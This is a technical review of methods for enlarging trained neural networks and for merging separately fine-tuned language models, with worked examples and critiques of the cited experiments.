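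## What happens when a trained model is made larger or given new kinds of input?

A developer can enlarge a trained network without changing its answers, by adding units or layers that have no effect at first. When training resumes, the new parts may remain copies of the old ones and add nothing, or they may learn new material and damage the old abilities, sometimes even when the original weights stay fixed. New kinds of input, such as longer texts, new words or images, raise similar problems. Most of the experiments below used models with fewer than 11 billion parameters.

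### Growing a network without changing its output

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens introduced the best-known method of this kind, as Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, describe it, to avoid training every new design from scratch. If the trained network computes f(x; θ), they choose parameters θ′ for a larger network g so that

g(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) for every input x.

Function-preserving growth enlarges a trained network without changing the function it computes. It widens a layer by copying a randomly chosen unit with its incoming weights, then dividing the outgoing weights by the number of copies. It deepens a network of ReLU units by inserting a layer in which each unit passes on the value of one unit below it. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a second ReLU leaves them unchanged. This way of adding depth fails with the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, because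 applying it a second time changes the values.

They tested widening on an image classifier by first training a narrow version, with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, and then widening it to full size. The widened network learned faster than one that received random new units, and it reached the same final accuracy as a full-sized network trained from scratch. By contrast, the network that Berariu and colleagues trained first on half of CIFAR-10 never caught up, but they had enlarged the dataset rather than the network.

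Net2Net's widening method was still in use in 2026, when *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* adopted it as the main baseline for enlarging language models, partly because it had been the strongest widening method in a 2024 comparison.

### Splitting one unit into two

Suppose a hidden ReLU unit has two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and an outgoing weight of 4. For the input (1, 0), the unit outputs 1 and the network outputs 4. Splitting the unit into two copies, each with an outgoing weight of 2, keeps the network's output at 2 + 2 = 4. The output for every other input also stays the same.

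Let the target be 5, the loss half the squared error, and the learning rate 0.1. One step of gradient descent then gives these weights:

| Network | Outgoing weights | Incoming weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 4.1 | (1.4, 1) |
| Split into 2 and 2 | 2.1 and 2.1 | (1.2, 1) and (1.2, 1) |
| Split into 3 and 1 | 3.1 and 1.1 | (1.3, 1) and (1.1, 1) |

With the even split, both copies receive the same gradients and stay identical, like the cloned units described earlier, so the split adds no capacity.

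The uneven split also begins with an output of 4. But the gradient for a unit's incoming weights depends on its outgoing weight, so the first copy's incoming weights change three times as much as the second's. After one step, the copies have started to become different features, responding differently to the first input (1.3 against 1.1) and equally to the second.

Adam weakens this effect because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. With no gradient history, it would turn gradients of 3 and 1 into steps of nearly the same size, so the incoming weights would separate only later, as the ratio between the outgoing weights changed.

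Adding a little noise can also separate the copies. If the second copy's incoming weights are 1.01 and 0.99 instead of 1 and 1, the two units produce slightly different outputs and receive different gradients. The network's output also changes slightly, from 4 to 4.02 in this example. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens recommend such noise unless training already includes some randomness that treats the copies differently, such as dropout, which switches off random units at each step.

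*μpscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a developer duplicates a network's units and rescales the learning rates to match, the wide network computes the same function as the narrow one at every step of training. In the example, the learning rate doubles for the incoming weights and halves for the outgoing ones. The two copies then move to (1.4, 1) with outgoing weights of 2.05 each, which add up to the original unit's 4.1. The proof also covers Adam and most standard architectures, given suitable settings. Unless the developer adds noise to the copies, the larger model therefore costs more to train but performs no better than the smaller one.

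Ma and colleagues therefore add noise after copying and adjust its size to the network's width. They prove that in the limit of infinite width, this noise neither overwhelms what the small model had learned nor vanishes.

### Can training separate the copies?

Joudaki and colleagues used widened networks to test their theorem about cloned units, which explains why identical copies stay identical. They trained a base network, then built a wider one whose units formed blocks with identical outputs. They widened the layers of simple networks, added channels to image networks, and enlarged the features of vision transformers. They then trained the base and widened networks on the same task.

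To measure how far the copies had separated, they calculated how much of the variation in each unit's output the average of its block explained. A score of 1 means the units in a block are still identical, and a score of 0 means the block's average explains none of the variation.

In the simple networks, copies stayed identical under ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The random batches did not separate them because both copies process the same batch. Adam did not separate them either if its running averages were reset when the copies were made. Gradient noise and dropout did separate the copies, and stronger noise usually worked faster. Normalisation layers can stop units from freezing, but they did not separate copies that were already exact.

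Vision transformers also escaped but stayed close to this region. This matters for growth because a network can escape exact duplication and still use little of its new capacity. Joudaki and colleagues leave open whether a network that has escaped can find solutions as good as it could from a fresh start.

### The smoothest start is not always the best

Growth saves more computation if it happens well into pretraining, because more of the training is done at the smaller size. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, studied such late growth in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, called experts. The model had 2.5 billion parameters, of which 0.5 billion were active for any token. They doubled the inner width of its experts after 100 billion tokens of training, then trained it on another 100 billion.

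The researchers compared several ways of setting the new weights, with and without rescaling to keep the typical size of each layer's outputs constant. Without rescaling, the loss was closer to its old value immediately after the growth but ended up higher. Among the rescaled versions, copying the weights on both sides of the new units gave the worst final result, because the copies then received identical gradients. The problem occurred with both AdamW, a variant of Adam, and Muon, an optimiser that works quite differently.

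The solution keeps the copied weights but clears the optimiser's running averages for the new weights only, so that equal gradients produce unequal steps. It also temporarily raises the new weights' learning rate. This took up to 35% less compute than training a model of twice the width from scratch.

A much smaller experiment suggests that the best start also depends on how long training continues. In *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, Unlu (2026) doubled the width of an 8.5-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories, creating two versions that initially computed the same function as the original. One duplicated every unit exactly. The other placed the old network in half of the new width and left the rest dormant at first.

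The exact copies did better in every 16-step comparison. After 128 steps, they were still ahead when training included shuffled data and dropout, but without this randomness the half-dormant version did better in all three comparisons. This is consistent with exact copies needing dropout to become different from each other. However, Unlu changed the shuffling and dropout together, and results from such a tiny model over 128 steps are weak evidence about full pretraining.

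A model can be enlarged without copying old units and still start with its old outputs unchanged. *SCALE* (2025) describes a way to add units that receive signals from the old units but send none back. The weights inside the new part can start at any values because they cannot affect the old outputs. However, the new units can improve the model's old predictions only if training at some point connects them to the output.

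### Inserting new blocks into a language model

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which calculates an adjustment and adds it to the signal passing through:

y = x + B(x).

A block whose B(x) is zero passes the signal on unchanged, so a developer can insert any number of them without altering the model's answers. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) did this with Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 blocks. It inserted a copy of every fourth block directly after the original and set the matrices that produce the copy's output to zero. The enlarged model had 40 blocks and 8.3 billion parameters.

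Whether a new block can learn depends on which of its weights start at zero. Suppose the block adds u × a to the signal, where a is its internal activity and u its output weight. If u is 0 and a is 3, the block adds nothing, but the gradient for u is proportional to 3, so u starts to change. Once u is no longer zero, the internal weights receive gradients too. If a were also zero and stayed there, neither u nor the internal weights would receive a gradient, and the block could never learn. *LLaMA Pro* rejected an earlier method, which zeroed the scale of the normalisation layers, because it would cause this kind of failure.

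The developers then froze the original blocks and trained only the new ones, which have about 1 billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. Training took about a week on 16 processors. The table compares the result with the original model and with CodeLLaMA, a version of Llama 2 whose developers trained all its weights on 500 billion tokens.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) |
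|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.9 | 78.6 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| LLaMA Pro | 47.9 | 77.9 | 17.9 | 28.7 |
| CodeLLaMA 7B | 31.1 | 60.8 | 5.2 | 33.5 |

LLaMA Pro more than doubled its coding score and kept its general abilities, while CodeLLaMA gained more in coding but lost much of its general knowledge. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the blocks added to LLaMA Pro, because the two models also differed in the amount and type of training data.

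A second experiment, on legal texts, compared the methods more directly. The first score is the average of five general language tests, on which the original Llama 2 scored 58.3. The second measures how well a model spots unfair terms of service.

| Method | General tests | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Eight new blocks, spread through the model | 56.7 | 75.1 |
| Eight new blocks at the top | 56.2 | 61.0 |
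| Eight new blocks at the bottom | 29.4 | 0.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.0 | 70.6 |
| LoRA | 58.2 | 65.3 |

Adding eight blocks spread through the model gave a better legal score than full fine-tuning and did slightly less damage to general abilities. If the two sets of tests are comparable, general knowledge still fell from 46.9 to 41.7, even though the original weights were frozen. *LLaMA Pro* overstates its results when it concludes that all the expanded models kept their general abilities. LoRA kept more of the old abilities but learned less of the new task.

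The model with new blocks at the bottom did badly on both. It scored close to chance on several multiple-choice tests. The new blocks had no effect when they were first inserted, so training them caused the damage. *LLaMA Pro* suggests that errors near the bottom spread through every later block.

### Frozen weights can still lose their function

Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, reports much heavier losses from a similar method. Lok enlarged a transformer from 12 to 48 layers, and from 253 million to 857 million parameters, by adding 36 blocks after the original ones. Each new block had the form

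x + αB(x),

where α, called a gate, started at zero. The enlarged model's output was at first identical to the original's. Lok then froze the original weights and trained the new blocks and gates, first on books and then on code.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 26 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if choosing among 26 equally likely tokens. Perplexity on the encyclopaedia text used for the original training rose from 25.9 to between 92 and 93 after training on books. Perplexity on the books then rose from 28 to 481 after training on code.

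Freezing the old blocks did not prevent this because every answer now passes through the new blocks, which can change whatever the old ones produce. But freezing did make the damage to the original ability reversible. Setting all the gates back to zero would make the model compute exactly what it did before the growth, though it would lose what it had learned since. What it learned from the books cannot be recovered as easily, because the same new blocks learned the books and then the code.

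Freezing alone therefore cannot explain why LLaMA Pro kept so much. LLaMA Pro spread eight new blocks among the 32 in a much larger model, whereas Lok added 36 after the original 12. Their training data also differed, and no experiment has yet separated these factors.

Lok mainly wanted to know whether the added capacity survives. Each of the 36 gates offers one way to change the model's output, and Lok counted how many of these ways were independent of one another and of a sample of changes to the old weights. The count was 36 after growth and after training on the new domains. It stayed at 36 even when Lok trained the whole model in a way that caused forgetting, raising perplexity on the encyclopaedia text to between 125 and 127.

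This is good evidence that a model can forget for reasons other than a lack of room, but weaker evidence that the grown model stayed plastic. Each of the 36 changes affects about 13 million output numbers, and a direction counts if it is more than a thousandth as strong as the strongest one, so a full count is easy to reach. Lok did not measure whether models with a higher count learn new tasks faster, but proposes this as future work.

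### Repeating, skipping and swapping layers

Depth up-scaling enlarges a model by repeating layers without setting any part of them to zero. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, started from Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. They made two copies, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined what was left. The resulting 48-layer model consists of the original's layers 1 to 24 followed by its layers 9 to 32.

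This changes the model's output, because layer 9 now receives the output of layer 24 instead of layer 8. Kim, Park and colleagues report that performance first fell below the original model's, then recovered quickly with further pretraining. They removed the 16 layers around the join to make recovery easier. Running the whole model twice would have fed the output of layer 32 into layer 1, which had previously received only token vectors.

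After further pretraining, the enlarged model averaged 66.0 on six standard tests, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B. Its score on school mathematics rose most, from 37.8 to 55.5, while its score on general knowledge rose only from 64.2 to 65.5. The comparison does not include a Mistral 7B with the same extra training, so some of the gain may come from the data rather than the added layers.

*Yi* (2024), a report on open models from the company 01.AI, describes an enlargement that did less damage. The developers expanded a model from 6 billion to 9 billion parameters by repeating 16 of its middle layers, and performance fell very little even before further training. The added layers had cosine similarity scores close to 1. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and a score of 1 means they point the same way. According to the report, this suggests that the added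 layers hardly alter the signal.

In mixture-of-experts models too, *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) found that enlarging the model changed its outputs without a severe immediate loss of accuracy, and that widening it usually did less harm than deepening it.

The structure of the transformer helps explain this tolerance. Because each layer only adds an adjustment, the original signal still gets through if a developer repeats, skips or moves a layer. Take a signal of 10, a layer A that adds 1, and a layer B that adds 5% of whatever it receives:

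| Layers applied | Output |
|---|---|
| A, then B | 11.55 |
| B, then A (swapped) | 11.50 |
| A only (B skipped) | 11.00 |
| A, then B twice (B repeated) | 12.13 |

If two neighbouring layers make only small adjustments, swapping them should change the output less, and so do less harm, than skipping or repeating one. Each layer still makes its adjustment, and only its input is slightly different. A small adjustment can still be crucial. If a layer changes only one number out of thousands, but later layers use that number to determine whether a sentence contains "not", skipping the layer could reverse the model's answer even though the cosine similarity stayed near 1.

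The first and last layers of the network are probably the most fragile. The first layers receive token vectors that no other layer has been trained to handle, and the last layers must produce vectors that the output layer can turn into a prediction. SOLAR and Yi both kept the original layers at each end in place and repeated only those in the middle. Their results are therefore evidence only that the middle of the network tolerates repetition.

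### Does a longer-trained model benefit less from growth?

Growth gives a model more parameters, but it does not remove the effects of long pretraining. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments in two stages. In the first stage, they pretrained a small model on D₁ tokens. In the second, they either enlarged it and continued on the same data, or kept its size and trained it on code or mathematics. After D₂ tokens of the second stage, the loss on unseen text closely followed

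L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E,

where the other letters stand for positive constants fitted to the results. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove.

The power of D₁ means that a model trained longer in the first stage starts the second at a lower loss, but the term α₃ log D₁ means that it then improves more slowly. As an invented example, suppose the exponent on D₂ is −0.10 after a short first stage and −0.05 after a long one. Ten times as many second-stage tokens would then remove 21% of the reducible loss after the short stage but only 11% after the long one.

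The slowdown was stronger when Liew and Kato enlarged a model than when they trained one on new material. When they doubled a model by stacking copies of its layers, leaving the α₃ term out of the formula raised the typical prediction error from 0.0028 to 0.0078. For training on code, the error rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0021.

The term mattered just as much when they enlarged checkpoints from before the learning rate fell. So the falling rate, which Rofin and colleagues consider a major cause of forgetting in longer-trained models, cannot fully explain this slower improvement.

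Although the longer-trained model improves more slowly, the formula predicts that a longer first stage lowers the final loss as long as log D₂ is less than α₁/α₃. With invented values of α₁ = 0.15 and α₃ = 0.006, the limit is log D₂ = 25, or about 72 billion tokens of second-stage training. Beyond that, the model with less pretraining would have the lower loss. The real limit depends on the fitted constants, and Liew and Kato warn that the formula has limitations at very large token counts.

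It is also unclear how much of the slowdown is a loss of plasticity. A model that has already learned the easier patterns has only the harder ones left, so it would improve more slowly even if its ability to learn were intact. But if the formula correctly predicts the crossing, this cannot be the full explanation, because a head start alone should not cause a model to fall behind.

### Longer texts, new words and images

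New kinds of input also raise the question of whether the model's old function survives. A developer can add images without changing the model's response to ordinary text. Adding words to the vocabulary changes that response slightly, and the usual ways of extending the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) may change it for every input.

Many language models encode a token's position by rotating parts of its internal vector, with a larger angle for later positions. A model trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens has never processed the angles for position 16,000. One solution is to divide all positions by 4, which turns 16,000 into 4,000. The angles then fall within the range used in training, but neighbouring tokens are only a quarter of a position apart, a spacing the model was not trained on. This changes the input even for short texts, although the weights stay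 the same.

The model needs further training to repair this, and developers should then test it on both short and long texts. Average loss on long texts is a weak test because a model can often predict the next word from the last few sentences. It is better to ask the model about a fact that appears only near the beginning of a long document.

Each token added to a model's vocabulary needs a new vector at the input and another at the output. The model computes an output score for every token, and a token's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Suppose the sum for the old vocabulary is 1,000,000 and a developer adds 10,000 tokens with scores of 0. Each new token adds 1 to the sum, so the probability of every old token falls by about 1% and their ranking stays the same.

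The disturbance can be larger at the input. If "cardiomyopathy" used to be split into four existing tokens and is now a single new one, the model can't use what it learned about those four to process the word until the new token's vector is trained. Starting from the average of the four old vectors would preserve some of that information. Inputs without new tokens are unaffected, so testing only on such texts would miss the damage.

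Developers commonly add image input by using a separate network to turn a picture into a list of features, and a small connecting layer to convert those features into vectors like the model's token vectors. If they train only the connecting layer, the model's answers to prompts without images stay the same, but it can use only the visual details that its existing weights can interpret.

Training the language model's own weights too removes both this limit and the guarantee. In the OLMo-1B experiments by Springer and colleagues, for example, later checkpoints lost more of their text abilities than earlier ones when fine-tuned on images. Training the connecting layer first may reduce the damage, since a random one would initially send large, misleading gradients into the rest of the model. Kumar and colleagues found that a similar order of training protected the features of image classifiers.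 Inserting new blocks is another possibility, but *LLaMA Pro* tests this only on text and leaves multimodal models to future work.

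## Can separately fine-tuned models be merged into one?

Separately fine-tuned models can sometimes be merged into one by combining their parameters. Some pairs of models keep nearly all their abilities, but merging eight at once often seriously damages the abilities of at least one. Merging tests whether one set of parameters, reached by simple arithmetic, can handle the tasks of several models. It doesn't test whether a model can still learn, because it involves no further training. The experiments below used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

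### The barrier between two good models

Let θ_A and θ_B be the parameters of two trained models with the same architecture. The straight line between them consists of the points

(1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α running from 0 to 1.

At α = 0.5, this is the plain average. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) measures the loss barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the higher of the losses at its two ends.

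Take a model with a single parameter θ and the loss (θ² − 1)². It has two perfect solutions, −1 and 1.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Loss | 0 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 | 0 |

The barrier is 1, and the average of the two perfect models is the worst model on the line.

A second parameter φ can provide a path around the barrier. If the loss is (θ² + φ² − 1)², every point on a circle of radius 1 has zero loss, so a curved path connects the two solutions without the loss rising. The straight line between them still passes through the centre of the circle, where the loss is 1. The curved path doesn't help with averaging the models, because their average lies on the straight line. Two models are linearly connected if there is no barrier on that line.

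### Why a shared base helps

Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, and averaging their weights can then destroy that function. Suppose a network has two hidden ReLU units. The first has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. An input of 3 activates only the first unit, which contributes 3 to the output, and an input of −3 activates only the second, which contributes −3. The output therefore always equals the input.

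Swapping the two units leaves this function unchanged. But averaging the original and swapped networks sets every weight to the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

A layer of just 10 units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so networks trained from different random starts will almost never have their units in the same order. Fine-tuning starts from a base model whose units already have settled roles, and Song and Zheng explain that the fine-tuned copies keep the base model's order.

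Copies of one base also tend to stay close together. Song and Zheng give a bound for two trained models at a distance D from each other. Averaging them raises the loss above the mean of their two losses by at most

LD²/8,

where L is the greatest curvature of the loss surface. Halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter. In the one-parameter example, L is 8 between the two solutions and D is 2, so the bound is 4, while the actual rise is 1. Nobody knows L for a large network, so the bound explains why closeness helps but can't predict whether a given merge will work.

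In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pairs of copies of T5-base, a small language model, and measured performance at 24 points on the straight line between their weights. Performance stayed high along the line when the two copies had seen the same data in a different order. It also stayed high when they were trained on separate halves of a dataset, which rules out shared memorised examples as the reason.

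The exception was adapters, small modules that developers insert into a frozen model and train. When two sets of adapters started from different random values, performance dropped significantly along the straight line between them, although Qin and colleagues found a curved path that avoided the drop. This fits the explanation based on the order of units, since the units in the two sets had no common order at the start.

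### Models from one base that do not connect

Models fine-tuned from the same base can still have a barrier between them. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues studied copies of BERT, a model often used to classify text, that had been fine-tuned on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training data and the random initial weights of their output layer, and they did about equally well on ordinary test questions.

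The models did very differently on a diagnostic set designed to catch shortcuts. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" shares most of its words with "The dog scared the cat" but does not follow from it, so a model that judges by shared words will get this wrong.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that did best on this set with the five that did worst. Copies within each group were linearly connected, but there was a barrier between the two groups. The barrier appeared in the loss on ordinary MNLI questions as well as the diagnostic ones. Reordering the units did not seem to remove it, because an alignment algorithm found nothing to reorder. Group membership predicted the diagnostic scores well, but sharpness predicted them poorly.

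They found similar groups in a task that involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing. As training continued, some copies near the edge of the worse group moved towards the better one, but those in the middle of the worse group moved deeper into it. Longer training would therefore not have brought all the copies together.

Qin and colleagues may have seen no such split because they used a different model and repeated each comparison only three times. A developer who plans to average two models can check for a barrier by scoring a few points on the line between their weights, which takes no training.

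### Adding task vectors

Most merging methods work with task vectors. The task vector of model A is its fine-tuned parameters minus those of the base, τ_A = θ_A − θ₀. The three simplest methods combine task vectors as follows:

- Plain averaging adds the mean of the task vectors to the base.
- Task arithmetic adds their sum, multiplied by a number λ that the developer chooses. With two models, λ = 0.5 gives the plain average.
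- TIES first trims each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero. For each weight, it then chooses the sign with the larger total change and averages only the changes that have that sign.

The table applies them to two invented models with four weights. TIES trims the smallest change in each.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in model A | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.02 | −0.40 |
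| Change in model B | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| Plain average | +0.50 | +0.15 | −0.14 | −0.20 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.8 | +0.80 | +0.24 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| TIES | +0.50 | +0.80 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

Averaging roughly halves the changes to weights 3 and 4, even though each change matters to only one model, while TIES keeps them in full. On weight 2, where the two models' changes have opposite signs, averaging nearly cancels them, while TIES keeps all of A's change and none of B's. Whether that is better depends on how much B's ability relied on its change to that weight.

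When two models have learned different tasks, the absence of a barrier between them doesn't ensure that their average does both tasks well. Suppose the loss on task A is 0 for model A and 4 for model B, and rises evenly along the line between them. There is no barrier, but the average has a loss of 2 on task A. Qin and colleagues saw this pattern between T5 models fine-tuned on two datasets of sentence pairs from different sources. Along the line, the score on one dataset fell almost steadily while the score on the other rose. For the average to do both tasks well, the line has to pass through a region where both losses are low.

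### Merging eight models at once

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how often merging fails. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of short language tests, to produce 64 checkpoints. They then merged the eight checkpoints from each base model into one model.

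They used the three methods above and two others: DARE, which drops some changes at random and enlarges the rest, and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc. They also formed 25 groups of eight LoRA adapters for the open model Mistral-7B and merged each group with the first three methods.

Their measure, the merging loss, is

(merged model's score / specialist's score − 1) × 100%.

Averaging the eight specialists fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B reduced the score on QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, from 95.3 to 88.3. The merging loss, which is the relative change in score, is about −7%. On WNLI, a task of working out what a pronoun refers to, the score fell from 78.9 to 19.7, a merging loss of −75%.

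| Task, Qwen2.5-7B | Specialist | Average | Task arithmetic | SLERP | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 86.1 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| QNLI | 95.3 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
| QQP (same question?) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| WNLI | 78.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

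With plain averaging, the mean merging loss over the eight tasks ranged from 14% to 29% across the base models. Two thirds of the adapter groups lost more than 30% on their worst task, and only one stayed within 10% of the specialists' performance.

Cao and colleagues call these failures merging collapse and conclude that they depend far more on the task than on the method. The GLUE results differed significantly between tasks (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶) but not between methods (p = 0.575).

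The table supports the second half of that conclusion. Four methods barely reduced performance on sentiment classification, while every method severely reduced it on WNLI. But the method clearly matters too. On QNLI, TIES lost 31 points while averaging lost only 7, and DARE scored zero on two tasks. A test that included all of DARE's results should probably have found an effect of method.

The experiment also doesn't justify the name "merging collapse", because a single merged model per method cannot show whether the loss was abrupt. Adding the task vectors in small steps, by raising λ from zero, would show at what point each ability is lost.

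### What the WNLI and QQP scores mean

WNLI appears to have only 71 questions, since all the Qwen models' scores fit that number. The fall from 78.9 to 19.7 would then be from 56 correct answers to 14. Random variation on 71 questions is about 6 points, far too little to explain this drop. But averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP differ by only one or two questions, which is within that variation, so the differences between them are meaningless.

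The low score is also odd because it is much worse than guessing. WNLI questions have two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of them right, but this model got only 14 of 71. If every answer it gave was one of the two options, reversing them all would make 57 correct, one more than the specialist. The table shows the same calculation for the other Qwen models, merged by plain averaging.

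| Model | Specialist | Merged | Merged, answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.2 | 38.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 19.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.5 | 12.7 | 87.3 |

The reversed scores rise with model size, as the specialists' scores do. This would make sense if the merged models could still solve the task but swapped its labels. For example, if "1" meant "follows" in WNLI but "does not follow" in the other inference tasks, a merged model that used the more common labeling would give the wrong label whenever its inference was correct.

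The merged models may instead have produced invalid answers, which would count as wrong. DARE's scores of zero suggest that this can happen. The score alone is therefore poor evidence that merging destroyed the ability, but reading the wrong answers would show whether they were invalid.

On QQP, by contrast, the merging loss probably understates the damage. Five methods produced merged 7B models that scored exactly 63.2, and two of those methods gave the same score at 3B. Most likely, these models gave the same answer to every question, and that answer is right 63.2% of the time. If so, the merged models had lost the ability entirely, but the merging loss is only 28%. On a task with evenly split answers, the same failure would produce a loss of almost half.

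The results therefore differ between tasks partly because a constant answer scores higher on some tasks than on others. The damage to QQP looks worse than the reported loss suggests, and the damage to WNLI may be easier to reverse. A fairer measure would subtract the score of a constant answer before comparing tasks and check WNLI for reversed labels.

### Do conflicting changes explain the damage?

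TIES assumes that merging fails when models change the same weights in opposite directions. Cao and colleagues tested this by merging all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists and comparing the losses with four measures of conflict between task vectors, such as the share of weights changed in opposite directions. None was significantly correlated with the losses under any method (p-values from 0.085 to 0.98).

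A measure based on internal representations did better. Cao and colleagues gave the specialists the same 40 inputs, five from each task, and measured how far apart their last-layer representations were. Pairs with more similar representations merged better under four of the five methods (again, all except DARE), with p-values of 0.006 or less.

This favours representations over weight conflicts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-values. With 28 pairs, only a correlation stronger than about 0.37 is significant. A p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33, and 0.001 to about 0.59. Weight conflicts could therefore still have a moderate effect that is too small to establish with so few pairs. The pairs are also not independent, because each specialist appears in seven of them.

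Cao and colleagues also used their measure to improve a merge. In one adapter group, TIES lost 70.8% on the worst task. They replaced that task with others whose representations were closer to the rest of the group, and the worst loss fell to 17.8% in one new group and 19.1% in another. However, almost any replacement for the failed task would lower the worst loss. A randomly chosen replacement would be a useful control.

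### How much does the theory prove?

Cao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Each model represents an input as a point in a space of d dimensions. Δ is the largest distance between any two specialists' representations. The distortion of a merged model is its squared distance from the specialist whose representation is furthest from its own. Their introduction claims that no method that takes weighted averages can bring the distortion below

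Δ² · d / (2(d + 1)).

Two specialist models are enough to test the claimed minimum distortion. If their representations are at 0 and 2 on a line, Δ is 2, and the midpoint is 1 away from each, which gives a distortion of 1, or Δ²/4. The claimed minimum is 4 × 2/6, or 1.33, in two dimensions and nearly 2 in thousands of dimensions. The midpoint's distortion is lower than both, so the claim is false for two models whenever the dimension d is greater than 1.

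The theorem in the body of the paper reverses the inequality. It states that some weighted average always has a distortion no greater than this amount, and that no merged model can have a distortion below Δ²/4.

The lower limit of Δ²/4 holds for every arrangement of the specialists. The larger value is needed only in the worst arrangement, when they are all equally far apart. For example, if three representations form an equilateral triangle, the best point is the centre, whose squared distance from each corner is Δ²/3, matching the formula for d = 2. Eight models span at most seven dimensions, so their worst case is 7/16 of Δ², however large d is.

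The triangle also contradicts the theorem's claim that Δ²/4 is always attainable. The best possible distortion depends on how all the representations are arranged, not on Δ alone.

The theorem also depends on two restrictive assumptions. The first is that every weighted average of the specialists has the same low training loss, but if that were true, averaging would not have damaged their performance so badly. The second is that averaging the weights exactly averages the representations. The theory gives a reason to measure distances between representations, but it does not establish which tasks can be merged.

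### Is mergeability a property of the model or of the pair?

Two groups gave different answers to this question. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) treat mergeability as a property of a single task vector. They score a vector by merging it several times with randomly chosen others and averaging the merged models' performance on that vector's own task.

In the main experiment, researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 824 factual questions that Llama-3.2-3B had answered wrongly, using encyclopaedia text about the question's subject. Training corrected 639 of the answers. The researchers then merged each successful adapter with 50 others at a time using KNOTS, which aligns adapters before combining them. Some adapters survived merging much more reliably than chance would explain if all were equally robust.

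Adapters were more likely to survive merging if the base model had already given the correct answer nearly as much probability as the wrong answer it ranked highest. This was the best predictor, and the size of the weight changes hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with adapters for 81 whole tasks, performance after merging was higher on tasks the base model had already done well.

A simple explanation is that merging weakens every change made by training. Suppose training raises the correct answer's probability by 0.5 relative to its rival, and a fifth of this gain, 0.1, remains after merging. The correct answer then overtakes its rival if it trailed by 0.05 before training, but not if it trailed by 0.3.

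The result for whole tasks may be even weaker evidence about the adapters. If the base model scores 90% on a task, a merged model can score about 90% even if it keeps none of the adapter's effect. The share of the adapter's improvement that remains after merging would be a better measure.

To test whether an adapter's partners affect how well it merges, Rahamim and colleagues took adapters that had survived every merge and combined them with groups of less robust ones. The robust adapters' accuracy stayed nearly constant, which the researchers took as evidence that mergeability depends mainly on the adapter itself. But these adapters had already been selected for surviving merges with random partners. The mergeability score also averages over partners, so it would hide a bad match with a particular one. And when the researchers merged only a few adapters, the ones with higher scores no longer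 did consistently better.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, argue that how well a model merges depends on both the model it is merged with and the merging method. They fine-tuned an image model separately on each of 20 classification tasks and merged all 190 possible pairs by five methods. They calculated 28 measures of similarity for each pair and used them to fit a formula that predicts the merged model's performance. They tested the formula on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting.

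The predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.45 to 0.70 on average, depending on the method and the size of the model. The most important measures also varied. In the larger of the two image models, averaging and DARE had the same top five, while task arithmetic and TIES shared a different five. Similarity of internal activations, which resembles the measure favoured by Cao and colleagues, correlated with success at 0.45 under averaging but −0.08 under TIES.

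With every method, pairs of models merged worse when their gradients differed more, meaning that their losses responded differently to small changes in the weights.

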